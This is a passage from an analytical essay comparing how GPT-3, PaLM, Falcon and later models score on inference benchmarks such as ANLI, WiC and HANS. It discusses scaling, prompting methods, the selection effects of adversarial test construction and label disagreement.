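| PaLM 2 Large (2023) | not published | not published | 73.1 | 63.4 | 67.1 |
| Falcon-180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3,500 billion | 60.5 | 55.5 | 56.8 |

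Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and NVIDIA presented in January 2022, had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but gained little from them. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* gives results only for R2, with almost the same prompt wording as Brown and colleagues used. The model's few-shot score of 39.6% is 5.6 points above GPT-3's. With 1,000 items, the lead is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably real. The model had already scored 39.7% with one example, so adding more did not help. Its developers suggested that one example is enough to show the format, and that further examples on unrelated subjects add no useful knowledge.

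Google's PaLM followed three months later with nearly the same number of parameters and a one-shot R2 score nine points higher. It did better still with more examples. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reports 69.1%, 55.8% and 55.8% on the three rounds with an ordinary few-shot prompt. The best fine-tuned models in the GPT-3 paper had scored 73.8%, 50.7% and 48.3%, so a prompted model had now beaten models trained on ANLI itself on R2 and R3. nostalgebraist had thought this unlikely, but Finnveden was not greatly surprised.

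The prompt makes PaLM's result more impressive. Its six solved examples seem to come from MultiNLI, because their premises are short single sentences such as "Fun for adults and children." If so, PaLM, unlike the fine-tuned models, could not have learned the habits of ANLI's writers from its examples.

The one-shot scores are the fairer comparison with GPT-3. Almazrouei and colleagues say the PaLM one-shot tests reproduce the GPT-3 paper's set-up, and PaLM leads by 15 to 21 points on them. Wang and colleagues worded their few-shot prompt differently, asking whether one could conclude that the hypothesis is true and listing "yes", "no" and "it is not possible to tell" as options. The new wording may account for some of PaLM's further gain, which was 16.5 points on R1 but only 3.5 on R3.

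Almazrouei and colleagues found that the effect of a prompt can depend on model size. They gave Falcon models multiple-choice school science questions, with and without the options written out in the prompt. Including the options raised the 180-billion-parameter model's score from 63.7% to 83.5% but lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's from 44.5% to 27.4%, close to guessing. ANLI prompts always name the three labels, so the flat scores of the smaller GPT-3 models may partly reflect trouble with choosing from a list.

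The same models also improved on the other tests that GPT-3 had taken. These are one-shot scores again:

| Test | GPT-3 | Megatron-Turing | PaLM | Falcon-180B | PaLM 2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 80.2 | 83.6 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| WinoGrande | 73.2 | 73.7 | 83.7 | 85.1 | 83.0 |
| RTE | 70.4 | – | 78.7 | 80.1 | 79.3 |
| CB | 64.3 | – | 83.9 | 89.3 | 87.5 |
| WiC | 48.6 | 51.3 | 63.2 | 66.1 | 66.8 |

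PaLM's largest gains over GPT-3 were on ANLI, WiC and CB, which all require comparing two texts. These tests also had the most room for improvement. Falcon-180B did at least as well as PaLM 2 Large on HellaSwag, WinoGrande, RTE and CB, but scored 8 to 13 points lower on ANLI.

### Parameters, data and computation

Megatron-Turing and PaLM look like a puzzle if scale means the number of parameters. Scale also includes the amount of training text, and a standard estimate of training computation combines the two:

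computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting arithmetic operations. For each token, a parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training procedure calculates how to adjust that parameter.

| Model | Calculation | Operations | Relative to GPT-3 | R2, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
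| GPT-3 | 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 1 | 33.9 |
| Megatron-Turing | 6 × 530 billion × 270 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 | 2.7 | 39.7 |
| PaLM | 6 × 540 billion × 780 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8 | 48.7 |
| Falcon-180B | 6 × 180 billion × 3,500 billion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 12 | 55.5 |

The R2 scores rise in the same order as computation. Megatron-Turing trained on fewer tokens than GPT-3 and had only about one token for every two parameters. PaLM used nearly three times as much computation as Megatron-Turing, almost entirely because it trained on more text. Falcon-180B is barely larger than GPT-3 but trained on almost twelve times as many tokens, and it scored 22 to 28 points higher on the three rounds. This shows that 175 billion parameters were enough to do much better on ANLI than GPT-3 did.

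A later experiment suggests why the number of training tokens might matter so much. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters from scratch on 2 trillion tokens and tested them on R3 during training, with four solved examples in the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter model began to improve only after about 250 billion tokens and passed a fine-tuned BERT after about 500 billion. Megatron-Turing was trained on 270 billion tokens and GPT-3 on 300 billion. If the same threshold applied to them, their training ended soon after improvement could have begun, while PaLM's continued well past that point.

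That assumption is doubtful, because the threshold comes from one training run with a newer design and newer data, and larger models generally need fewer tokens to reach a given level of performance. Computation also cannot be the whole explanation. After 500 billion tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model had used about 2.1 × 10^23 operations, two thirds of GPT-3's total, but it was already scoring higher on R3 than a fine-tuned BERT, and GPT-3 had scored lower than a fine-tuned BERT. Better data or training methods probably made up the difference, though the two tests used different prompts.

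Size still matters when models train on the same amount of text, as all the GPT-3 models did. Madaan and colleagues found that R3 scores also rose with size among three later Meta models (8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters) that had all trained on the same number of tokens.

The content of its training data may also have helped PaLM. Megatron-Turing learned from filtered web pages, books, news, Wikipedia and scientific writing, with code making up under 2% of the mix. PaLM's data also included code, along with social media conversations. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) point to 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which GPT-3 and Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA scored near chance. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than chance on all 14, with slightly less training computation than GPT-3. Wei and colleagues suggest better data and design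 changes as reasons, but nobody had tested each difference separately because training a large model for every one would cost too much.

PaLM 2 Large's lead over Falcon is equally hard to explain. Almazrouei and colleagues suggest three possible reasons, the first being size, as they believed that PaLM 2 Large had about twice as many parameters as Falcon and had trained on a similar number of tokens. Google had also trained it on a mixture of objectives, whereas Falcon learned only to predict the next token. Finally, Falcon may have stopped training just short of a jump in its ANLI scores, since those scores climbed in steps during training while HellaSwag scores climbed smoothly. The PaLM 2 family shows a similar jump on ANLI, with gains of at most 5 points from Small to Medium and of 13 to 15 points from Medium to Large. But the same explanation could be given for any disappointing score,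 and Almazrouei and colleagues did not train Falcon further to check.

### Reasoning first, then voting

Researchers also raised PaLM's ANLI scores without further training by using chain-of-thought prompting. Each solved example in the prompt includes reasoning before the answer, and the model then writes its own reasoning before answering. In one example, the premise is "Fun for adults and children" and the hypothesis is "Fun for only children". The reasoning given is that "adults and children" contradicts "only children", so the answer is no.

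A single line of reasoning can go wrong at any step. Self-consistency, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced, reduces this risk in three steps:

1. Give the model a chain-of-thought prompt.
2. Have it answer the same item 40 times, choosing words with some randomness so that the reasoning varies.
3. Ignore the reasoning and take the answer that occurs most often.

Voting helps when the right answer is the most likely one but far from certain. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of reaching the right label and 30% and 20% chances of reaching the two wrong ones. The right label then wins a vote of 40 attempts about nine times in ten. If a wrong label is the most likely, voting increases the chance of error.

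| PaLM 540B | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard few-shot prompt | 69.1 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| Chain of thought, one answer | 68.8 | 58.9 | 60.6 |
| Self-consistency, 40 answers | 78.5 | 64.5 | 63.4 |

Together the two techniques added between 7.6 and 9.4 points. All of the gain on R1 came from voting, while most of the gain on R3 came from the reasoning. Voting may have added less on R3 because PaLM more often reached the same wrong answer through different reasoning. With voting, PaLM also beat the fine-tuned RoBERTa's 73.8% on R1, the last of the three 2020 records.

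These gains support the view that an ordinary few-shot prompt understates what a model can do. But they are smaller than the 15 to 21 point gap between PaLM and GPT-3 in the one-shot tests, and generating forty reasoned answers takes far more computation than generating a single label.

The techniques also depend on scale. Wei and colleagues report that on mathematical word problems, chain-of-thought prompting beats ordinary prompting only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. In OthersideAI's test, the original GPT-3 still scored 34% on R3 when asked for its reasoning. Better prompting and larger models therefore only partly compete as explanations for the higher scores, because the larger model benefited from a prompt that did not help the older one.

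In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) used voting to create training data for PaLM. They took 5,000 items from the R2 and R3 training data, hid the labels, and had PaLM answer each item 32 times. They then fine-tuned PaLM on the reasoning that led to the most common answer, whether or not that answer was right. With voting, PaLM's score rose from 63.4% to 67.9% on R3 and from 64.5% to 66.5% on R2.

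The change in PaLM's direct answers, given without written reasoning, is more telling. Their accuracy on R3 rose from 55.8% to 66.9%, so after self-training one direct answer was more accurate than a vote of 40 had been before. In instruction tuning, the labelled data may have created the ability, but PaLM's self-training used no correct labels for the ANLI items. The result is good evidence that PaLM's weights already held more skill at inference than its standard few-shot score showed, though it does not follow that GPT-3's did.

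Huang and colleagues also trained one version of PaLM on its own answers to questions from six datasets, including R2 and R3 but not R1. Its chain-of-thought score on R1 rose from 68.8% to 79.2%. They count R1 as a new task, which is generous, because R1 and R2 have the same format and both draw their contexts from Wikipedia.

### PaLM on older inference tests

The GPT-3 paper gave no scores on SNLI or MultiNLI, the tests with known cues in the wording, but PaLM's results partly fill that gap. With chain-of-thought prompts and one answer per item, PaLM scored 81.0% on a version of SNLI, 72% to 74% on the two parts of MultiNLI, and 68.8%, 58.9% and 60.6% on ANLI's three rounds.

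Scores were highest on SNLI, where the most labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone, and lower on MultiNLI, where fewer can. A model that relied on cues would produce that order, but differences in difficulty could also explain it, since SNLI's captions describe everyday scenes and ANLI requires more outside knowledge. The gap of only three to five points between MultiNLI and R1 is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the cue explanation, because the old cues are useless on R1 and losing them should have lowered PaLM's score more.

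### Word in Context after GPT-3

Scores on WiC improved later than those on ANLI, and less steadily. Megatron-Turing scored 58.5% few-shot, only slightly above GPT-3's 55.3% on the development set. DeepMind's Chinchilla, like GPT-3, did no better than chance with one example. PaLM then scored 63.2%.

Wei and colleagues cite WiC as an example of an emergent ability, which they define as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They point out that PaLM reads only from left to right, which Brown and colleagues had suspected was the cause of GPT-3's failure. Even so, scaling PaLM from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, with about ten times the computation, was enough to clearly improve its WiC score. This is stronger evidence for scale than a comparison of PaLM with GPT-3, because Google built both versions of PaLM in much the same way.

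The jump on WiC shows when the task became solvable with a standard prompt, not that it required a model of PaLM's size, since Brockman later got 60% from the original GPT-3 by changing the prompt. Two later models, PaLM 2 Small and Medium, did not make the jump. They scored 50.6% and 52.0% on WiC, although both did at least as well as PaLM on all three rounds of ANLI. Even PaLM 2 Large, at 66.8%, was well below the 76.1% record set by a fine-tuned model in 2020, so nostalgebraist's forecast held up better on WiC than on ANLI.

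The test itself may be part of the difficulty. In *WiC is Not WSD* (September 2026), Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues argue that WiC does not specify how finely a model should divide a word's meanings. In one of their examples, "club" means a social or sporting club in one sentence and a decision-making body in the other. Under the human label, these are the same meaning because both are organised groups, but a language model drew a finer distinction and answered "different".

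Researchers tested six open models with between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Because the models might have seen the original benchmark during training, the researchers built two new sets of sentence pairs, one with broad differences in meaning and one with fine ones. They also compared the usual question with a version that lists the word's possible senses. The table shows average accuracy in percent when the models answered without written reasoning.

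| Sentence pairs | Usual question | With senses listed |
|---|---|---|
| Broad distinctions | 74.9 | 81.0 |
| Fine distinctions | 67.7 | 71.9 |

With the usual question, the models correctly classified 94% of the broad pairs with different meanings but only 56% of those with the same meaning. The models could identify the words' broad senses, though. When they had to pick the right one for a single sentence from a list, and could reason first, they were right 93% of the time.

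Zhou and colleagues also had people review a sample of the models' apparent errors. The reviewers judged the model to be right in 76 of the 140 from the fine-grained set. That share may be too high, because they read the model's explanation before judging, and a plausible explanation could have persuaded them. Most items also had only one reviewer.

A WiC score therefore partly measures agreement with sense boundaries that the annotators never stated. This makes the test a poor measure of differences between near-perfect scores, but it can explain only part of GPT-3's failure. The newer models were tested on the same ambiguity and still got about two thirds of even the fine-grained pairs right, while GPT-3, with OpenAI's prompt, scored no better than chance on the test set.

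## What a test built to defeat models measures

GPT-3's low ANLI scores are evidence of weak inference only if a model that infers well would have scored high. That is a fairly safe assumption on an ordinary test, but ANLI's test sets contain only items that BERT or RoBERTa got wrong, and choosing items that way can lower a model's score regardless of its general ability.

### The selection effect

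Suppose a model answers 1,000 ordinary inference items and gets 900 right. Someone then makes a new test from the 100 it got wrong. The model scores 0% on the new test, which shows only that it makes some errors.

Now give the new test to a second model that is also right on 90% of ordinary items. Its score depends on how many errors the two models share:

second model's score = 1 − (errors both models make / errors the first model makes)

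| Overlap between the two models' errors | Shared errors | Second model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100 | 0% |
| Half | 50 | 50% |
| No more than coincidence | 10 | 90% |
| None | 0 | 100% |

With three labels, random guessing would score about 33% on this test. A model that shares more than two thirds of the first model's errors therefore scores worse than guessing, although it labels nine in ten ordinary items correctly.

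Something similar happened with ANLI. In round 2, the RoBERTa copies chose the writer's label for 83% of the hypotheses, even though the writers were trying to fool them. On the test set, which came from the remaining 17%, RoBERTa scored 19%. Results from Nie and colleagues for two models trained on the same ordinary data, SNLI and MultiNLI, also show the effect of overlap:

| Model | MultiNLI | R1 (written against BERT) | R2 (against RoBERTa) | R3 (against RoBERTa) |
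|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa | 90.8 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

RoBERTa outperforms BERT on MultiNLI and does far better on R1, where it correctly answers nearly half of the examples BERT got wrong. But it scores lower than BERT on the rounds written against RoBERTa, by a clear margin on R3. The RoBERTa tested here was closely related to the models targeted in those rounds, which had trained on more data, but was not one of them.

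### What follows for GPT-3

Nobody chose an ANLI item because GPT-3 had failed on it, which strengthens the sceptical reading in one respect. The procedure guaranteed that BERT would score low on R1, but it did not determine GPT-3's score. GPT-3 could have scored 80% or 90% if it had been good at inference and had made different errors from RoBERTa.

In another respect, the adversarial design weakens the sceptical reading. Writers aimed the items at the weaknesses of two other models, so GPT-3's score is a poor estimate of how often it would draw the right conclusion from an ordinary text. The procedure also removed every item that the target model answered correctly, including any that GPT-3 would have got right.

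It is unknown how much GPT-3's errors overlapped with RoBERTa's. Williams and colleagues compared several models' answers on ANLI and found strong correlations between some related models, such as 0.70 between BERT and its variant ALBERT. But a group that included the 2019 models XLNet and BART had slightly negative correlations with the RoBERTa family. GPT-3 differed from RoBERTa in design and training at least as much as XLNet and BART did.

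GPT-3's scores also lack the usual sign of shared errors, which is a score well below 33%. RoBERTa scored that low on the rounds written against it because the items misled it. GPT-3 scored close to 33% or above it, as a model would if it mostly guessed or favoured one label. A mixture of real ability and shared errors could average out to the same figure, so the score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

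### Filtering one test with 18 models

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, by Jason Phang and three colleagues, is the most thorough experiment on this problem. They made 18 filtered versions of each of four ordinary datasets (SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense), targeting a different model each time.

Like WinoGrande's filter, this one removed the items that simple classifiers usually got right, but its classifiers learned only from training items. The researchers then fully trained all 18 models and ran each on all 18 filtered tests.

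Filtering with a stronger target model made the test harder for all the models. Most of them scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the items left after filtering with the strongest model. The task, the source of the items and the models were the same in both cases. Anyone who saw only the second set of scores would conclude that the models had barely learned to do natural language inference.

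Filtering the tests also changed which models scored best. On SNLI and MultiNLI, the strongest filters left nearly all the scores within a range of about ten points, and the ranking depended heavily on which model was used to filter. Phang and colleagues note that some of this instability is expected, because scores near chance are noisy. But almost every model dropped several places when it was used as the filter, and none rose, which noise explains less well.

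A smaller test on ANLI used models trained on SNLI and MultiNLI but not on ANLI. About half scored at chance on R1. On R2 and R3, nearly all did, except for the largest versions of DeBERTa, a newer model. RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance on those two rounds. ANLI's items were therefore hard for models in general, and harder still for the model they were written to defeat.

This result matters for GPT-3 even though it was not among the 18 models, the largest of which had 1.5 billion parameters. Models that did well on MultiNLI scored at chance on R2 and R3, so GPT-3's similar scores do not rule out much better performance on ordinary inference, although they do not show it either.

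### The objections to adversarial benchmarks

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, accept the complaint that led people to build tests like ANLI. High-scoring systems fail on simple cases, and the standard tests no longer reveal improvements. They deny that collecting a model's failures is the remedy. A good benchmark, in their view, should meet four conditions:

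- A higher score means that a system is better at the task, across the full range of language the task involves.
- The labels are correct and unambiguous.
- The test is large or hard enough to detect small differences between systems.
- It does not reward harmful social biases.

Adversarial selection can violate the first condition in two ways. It removes questions that test skills the target model has mastered, so a new model could lose those skills without losing points. It also rewards models for differing from the target, so a developer could climb the rankings with a model that makes just as many errors but on different questions, for example by avoiding the text the target was trained on.

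Bowman and Dahl mention another kind of selection that affects tests outside this category. SuperGLUE's creators left out most of the submitted tasks because BERT already matched a majority vote of crowd workers on them. WiC, RTE and CB are among the tasks they kept. Nobody picked WiC's individual items to fool a model, but SuperGLUE's creators included the task partly because BERT was weak at it. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden worried that if researchers keep discarding whatever models can do, the remaining benchmarks may become narrow tasks that would seldom come up in practice.

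Bowman and Dahl remark that success with few examples is clear evidence of success more generally, though few-shot results were outside their subject. They don't make the same claim about failure. On that view, a later model's high few-shot score on ANLI would be more informative than GPT-3's low one.

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) makes the most direct attack on using ANLI to support scepticism about models. He warns that researchers who want to resist hype often end up describing models as less capable than they are, and adversarial tests are one of his main examples. Because people sometimes disagree with the majority label for good reasons, he argues, one could build a test on which a careful human scores 0%. He concludes that absolute scores on such tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

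He gives examples of papers that used ANLI results without mentioning how people had built the dataset. One by Talmor and colleagues cited them to show that language models ignore negation. He also criticises Linzen, whose argument supports the sceptical case, for citing a 2017 result about much weaker systems as a fact about current ones. To prevent this, he proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model.

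On ANLI, a test people designed to trick BERT and RoBERTa, GPT-3 scored near chance when prompted without fine-tuning, while fine-tuned models did better. Kiela and colleagues' remark that models remained far from human performance "on that task" still holds under these conditions, but the result does not establish that large language models cannot make inferences.

Calling a score "meaningless" is right for a target model, because the procedure fixes that model's score in advance, but it is too strong for GPT-3. People had checked ANLI's labels, and GPT-3 could not produce them with the prompts OpenAI used. It therefore failed on real problems, although they were hard and unrepresentative.

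These criticisms are not fully independent, because Samuel Bowman is an author of all three papers. He also led the creation of SNLI, one of the ordinary datasets that ANLI's creators wanted to improve on. But the experiment with 18 models does not depend on his opinions, and neither does the argument about selection, which is arithmetic.

### The defence

Nie and colleagues built ANLI because benchmarks were becoming too easy for new models. Machines took about 15 years to come close to human performance on MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, and about 7 years to pass it on ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs. GLUE lasted about a year before SuperGLUE replaced it. New rounds, written against each new model, were meant to keep ANLI hard and stop models from scoring well through shortcuts.

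Kiela and colleagues add that if people are going to depend on a system, its worst case matters more than its average case. This fits the sceptics' interest in robust inference, but it applies less well to GPT-3's score. ANLI's annotators searched for the worst cases of BERT and RoBERTa, so the benchmark measured neither the average case nor the worst case for GPT-3.

The selection effect also doesn't distort ANLI's verified error rate, which measures how often a model fails across all the hypotheses people write against it, including those it gets right. This rate fell by more than half between rounds 1 and 2, and on Wikipedia passages it fell again in round 3, to 6.9%. That is good evidence that the models were improving, provided the writers' skill stayed roughly constant. Bowman and Dahl recommend something similar, competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid items that fool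 each of several systems. Nobody measured GPT-3's verified error rate for ANLI.

There is also evidence that ANLI tests something useful outside ANLI. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa with and without ANLI's training items, then tried both versions on "stress tests" that other researchers had built to expose particular weaknesses. Adding ANLI's items raised accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, and on antonyms from about 79% to 84%. If ANLI contained only quirks of its target models, training on it should not have helped this much. Nie and colleagues also list negation and word overlap among the tests where ANLI was especially useful, but RoBERTa's scores on those two hardly changed.

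Kiela and colleagues concede that nobody can write items against models that do not exist yet, and call this "a very valid criticism". They partly address it by using several different models as targets. For a fourth round of NLI data, they used two models with different designs so that the items would depend less on the behavior of either one. They also recommend testing models on ordinary data alongside the adversarial kind. Such testing would have answered the main question about GPT-3. An ANLI item costs about a dollar, compared with 50 cents for a checked SNLI item, but they expect the adversarial tests to last longer.

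### The inferences ANLI requires

What ANLI contains also affects whether failure on it is good evidence about a model's ability to make inferences. The expert who labelled the development items for Williams and colleagues sorted the inferences into five main kinds, and an item can require more than one kind.

- *Reasoning* draws on facts that are not in the text, on part-whole relations, or on a sense of what is likely. In one item a motorcyclist hits a lamppost, and the reader has to conclude that the lamppost was stationary.
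- *Numerical* items depend on quantities, dates, ages or counting.
- *Basic* items turn on negation, comparison, cause and effect, words like "and" and "or", or relations between word meanings.
- *Reference* means working out which person or thing an expression stands for, including family relations.
- *Tricky* items involve rearranged sentences, implied meanings or wordplay.

The table shows how common each kind is and the average probability that three models gave to the correct label, both in percent. Spreading the probability evenly across the labels would give 33.

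| Kind | R1 | R2 | R3 | RoBERTa-Large | RoBERTa-Base | BERT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 58 | 63 | 64 | 45 | 36 | 31 |
| Numerical | 41 | 39 | 20 | 52 | 37 | 25 |
| Basic | 31 | 41 | 50 | 44 | 40 | 40 |
| Tricky | 30 | 29 | 26 | 45 | 34 | 24 |
| Reference | 25 | 29 | 28 | 41 | 31 | 28 |

Reference was the hardest kind overall, but the differences are small and the order varies. BERT-Base did worst on tricky and numerical items.

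Selection also distorts the ranking of which kinds of item are hardest. The RoBERTa-Large in the table is one of the round 3 target models and had trained on the first two rounds. It seems best at numbers partly because numerical items are concentrated in those rounds. On R3 alone, it gave the right label an average probability of only 20% on numerical items, lower than for any other kind. There is better evidence that reference is hard for RoBERTa-Base, which was not a target and had its lowest score, or tied for its lowest, on reference items in every round.

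This shows that the test covers a wide range of inferences, most of which a careful reader makes without noticing. It doesn't show which items GPT-3 got wrong. About half of the reasoning items are neutral, compared with a third of all items, so the reader often has to decide whether something is certain or just likely. Among the reasoning items, the round 3 model did worst on "debatable" ones, which often contain opinions and were three times as common in round 3 as in round 1.

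### Human agreement and disputed labels

Nie and colleagues did not have new people take the finished test, so the closest measure to a human score is how often the verifiers chose the writer's label. They did so 86.1% of the time for R1, 84.6% for R2 and 83.9% for R3, compared with 85.8% for SNLI and 85.2% for MultiNLI.

These percentages seem to describe the first two verifiers of the development and test items. An item could enter those sets only if at least one of the two agreed with the writer, so the other must have disagreed on about 28% of the R1 items, 31% of R2 and 32% of R3. Fleiss' kappa, the researchers' separate measure of agreement, gives the same shares.

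Verification was essential, because selecting a model's errors also selects mistakes in the labels. In rounds 2 and 3, the verifiers failed to confirm about half of the cases in which the model had disagreed with the writer. Phang and colleagues, who had no such check, saw the same tendency. When they filtered with a stronger model, the original annotators had agreed less about the remaining items. ANLI's agreement is close to that of ordinary datasets, so its checks probably removed most of the extra label errors. The comparison slightly favors ANLI, because an item stayed in only if a majority supported the writer's label.

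Some questionable labels passed verification. In one R3 item, Greg gives all the information he feels comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis is that he gave some of it. The official label is contradiction, and both verifiers agreed, because "some" usually suggests "not all" in conversation. The model answered entailment, which is the standard answer in logic. Other labels go out of date. One R2 item describes *Toolbox Murders* as both 41 and 15 years old. This was true in 2019, when the 1978 film was 41 and its 2004 remake was 15, but not in 2020, when GPT-3 was tested.

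The expert in Williams and colleagues' study disagreed with about 3% of the labels and found roughly another 3% ambiguous. These figures may be too low, because the expert had to know the official label to mark the inferences leading to it, and knowing an answer makes it easier to find a justification.

Work on other inference datasets shows how much more a second look can turn up:

- *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (2023) describes a project that collected 100 new labels for each of a set of SNLI and MultiNLI items. The majority label changed for 22% of them. The project had picked items on which the original annotators were divided, so the share for the full datasets would be lower.
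- *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) reports that people agree on NLI labels only 91% of the time even after researchers remove the problematic items.
- *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found errors in about 42.5% of the validation items in FOLIO, a test of logical inference, counting mistakes in the items' translations into formal logic. Correcting the two datasets it examined raised the accuracy of leading models by 11 to 23 points.

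ANLI has two plausible ceilings. Someone who judged like a typical verifier would score around 85%. A system that always gave the expert's answer would score about 95%, depending on its luck with the ambiguous items. A model could exceed 85% without understanding texts better than people do, because it can learn to predict the majority's choice where people disagree.

GPT-3's 40.2% on R3 is weak whether the ceiling is 100% or the verifiers' 83.9%, since it is more than 40 points below even the lower one. The choice of ceiling matters more for later models. PaLM 2 Large's 67.1% on R3 covers about half of the distance from chance to 100%, but two thirds of the distance from chance to 83.9%.

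Madaan and colleagues found that even Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of the Meta models they tested, stayed below 70% on R3. They also examined 40 of its MultiNLI errors by hand and found the label open to some dispute in every case. In one case, 31 of 100 people had chosen the same answer as the model. They did not do the same for ANLI, so it is unclear how many of the model's errors there are failures of inference.

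## Whether higher scores show robust inference

Prompted models went from near chance on ANLI's third round in 2020 to about two-thirds correct in 2023. Accuracy alone can't show whether the larger models learned to infer or just found subtler cues than the ones that revealed SNLI's labels. Some researchers have therefore built tests on which a known shortcut gives the wrong answer, and others have altered familiar items to see whether accuracy drops.

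### Sentences that share their words

HANS, which Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen built in 2019, targets one family of shortcuts. In ordinary NLI data, a hypothesis that repeats the premise's words usually follows from it, and a model can learn that regularity without learning any grammar. HANS has 30,000 short items that a program generated from templates, and in each one the hypothesis reuses words from the premise. The model only has to say whether the premise entails the hypothesis, so chance is 50%. The items punish three assumptions:

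- *Lexical overlap*: a premise entails any sentence made from its words. This fails for "The pilot called the nurse" and "The nurse called the pilot."
- *Subsequence*: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "The pilot near the nurse laughed" and "The nurse laughed."
- *Constituent*: a premise entails any complete clause inside it. This fails for "If the pilot called, the nurse left" and "The pilot called."

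Each assumption that HANS tests gives the right answer on half of its items, so a model that always relied on it would do no better than guessing. The vocabulary is very simple, so a model can't fail for lack of an obscure fact, as it can on ANLI. Nobody kept or dropped an item because of a particular model's answer, so HANS also avoids ANLI's selection effect. However, it is much narrower than ANLI, and its sentences are artificial.

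Megatron-Turing NLG, the 530-billion-parameter model that had gained only a little on ANLI, scored about 50% on HANS with no solved examples in its prompt and much higher with some. A handful of examples can't have taught it English grammar, so it must already have been able to tell many of these structures apart. But the examples could have helped either by clarifying what the question meant or by showing that overlapping words can mislead, and a reader with robust inference would not need the second kind of help.

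Later results make the innocent explanation more likely. Madaan and colleagues found the same pattern in Meta's Llama 3.1 models and in models from Mistral. Without examples, the models did badly on HANS and ANLI, but also on SNLI and MultiNLI, where shortcuts help. One example raised scores a lot on all four tests, and going beyond about ten added little. The models had no instruction tuning and had to answer with the letter of an option, so they probably struggled with the format.

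By 2025, instruction-tuned models could do fairly well on HANS with no examples. In *Pushing the boundary on Natural Language Inference*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. They compressed the models to save memory and asked them to reason step by step before answering. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| HANS items | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
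|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 88.8 | 89.3 | 91.0 |
| Subsequence | 73.4 | 78.3 | 76.0 |
| Constituent | 83.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |

These models clearly do more than match words. The results are encouraging except on the subsequence items, where the largest model still got about a quarter wrong and did slightly worse than the middle-sized one.

### Altered versions of ordinary tests

A model that relies on the quirks of a dataset should lose accuracy when those quirks change. In *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable*, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) measured that loss by testing a prompted model and fine-tuned RoBERTa models on ordinary items and on harder versions. They gave the prompted model 16 random examples from the same ordinary training data they used to fine-tune RoBERTa.

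Some of the harder versions came from AdvGLUE, which contains items from the GLUE collection of language tasks with small changes that an automatic attack found and people then filtered. For BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, the harder version was a contrast set, in which experts make the smallest edit to an item that changes the right answer. For MultiNLI it was HANS. For QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same, it was PAWS, where many pairs use nearly the same words with different meanings.

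Although the paper's title refers to GPT-3, Si and colleagues mostly prompted code-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model than the GPT-3 of 2020. They also call it GPT-3.5, and they used it because it was the most accurate model they had tried.

| Ordinary test → harder test | RoBERTa | Drop | GPT-3.5 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE → AdvGLUE | 91.7 → 51.7 | 40.0 | 84.2 → 69.3 | 14.9 |
| BoolQ → contrast set | 86.1 → 71.1 | 15.0 | 85.5 → 80.0 | 5.5 |
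| MultiNLI → HANS | 89.1 → 77.1 | 12.0 | 77.6 → 75.3 | 2.3 |
| QQP → PAWS | 89.0 → 39.5 | 49.5 | 83.5 → 73.7 | 9.8 |

RoBERTa started higher than GPT-3.5 every time but fell further. On PAWS it scored below the 50% that random guessing would give, as one would expect of a model that treats shared words as a sign of shared meaning. GPT-3.5 still got nearly three quarters of those items right. GPT-3.5's HANS score also bears on the doubt about Megatron-Turing, because the solved examples it was given came from MultiNLI and did not show that word overlap could mislead.

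However, the raw drop in accuracy on HANS makes GPT-3.5 look more robust than it was. MultiNLI has three labels and HANS has two, so random guessing scores about 17 points higher on HANS. As a share of the distance from chance to a perfect score, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 84% to 54% and GPT-3.5's from 66% to 51%. GPT-3.5 still fell less, but RoBERTa got slightly more HANS items right.

AdvGLUE may be unfair to RoBERTa. Its automatic attacks had to target some model, and if that model resembled RoBERTa, the test would exaggerate RoBERTa's weakness, as ANLI's later rounds do. Even so, GPT-3.5's loss of 15 points to small changes in wording is a real failure of robustness.

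It is also unclear how much scale contributed to the smaller drops. RoBERTa had trained on each dataset's full training set and could learn its quirks, while the sixteen examples in GPT-3's prompt were far too few for that. A small prompted model might also have shown small drops, because it would not have learned those quirks either. Comparing prompted models of several sizes on the same altered items would separate the effect of scale from that of prompting, but Si and colleagues compared one large prompted model with small fine-tuned ones.

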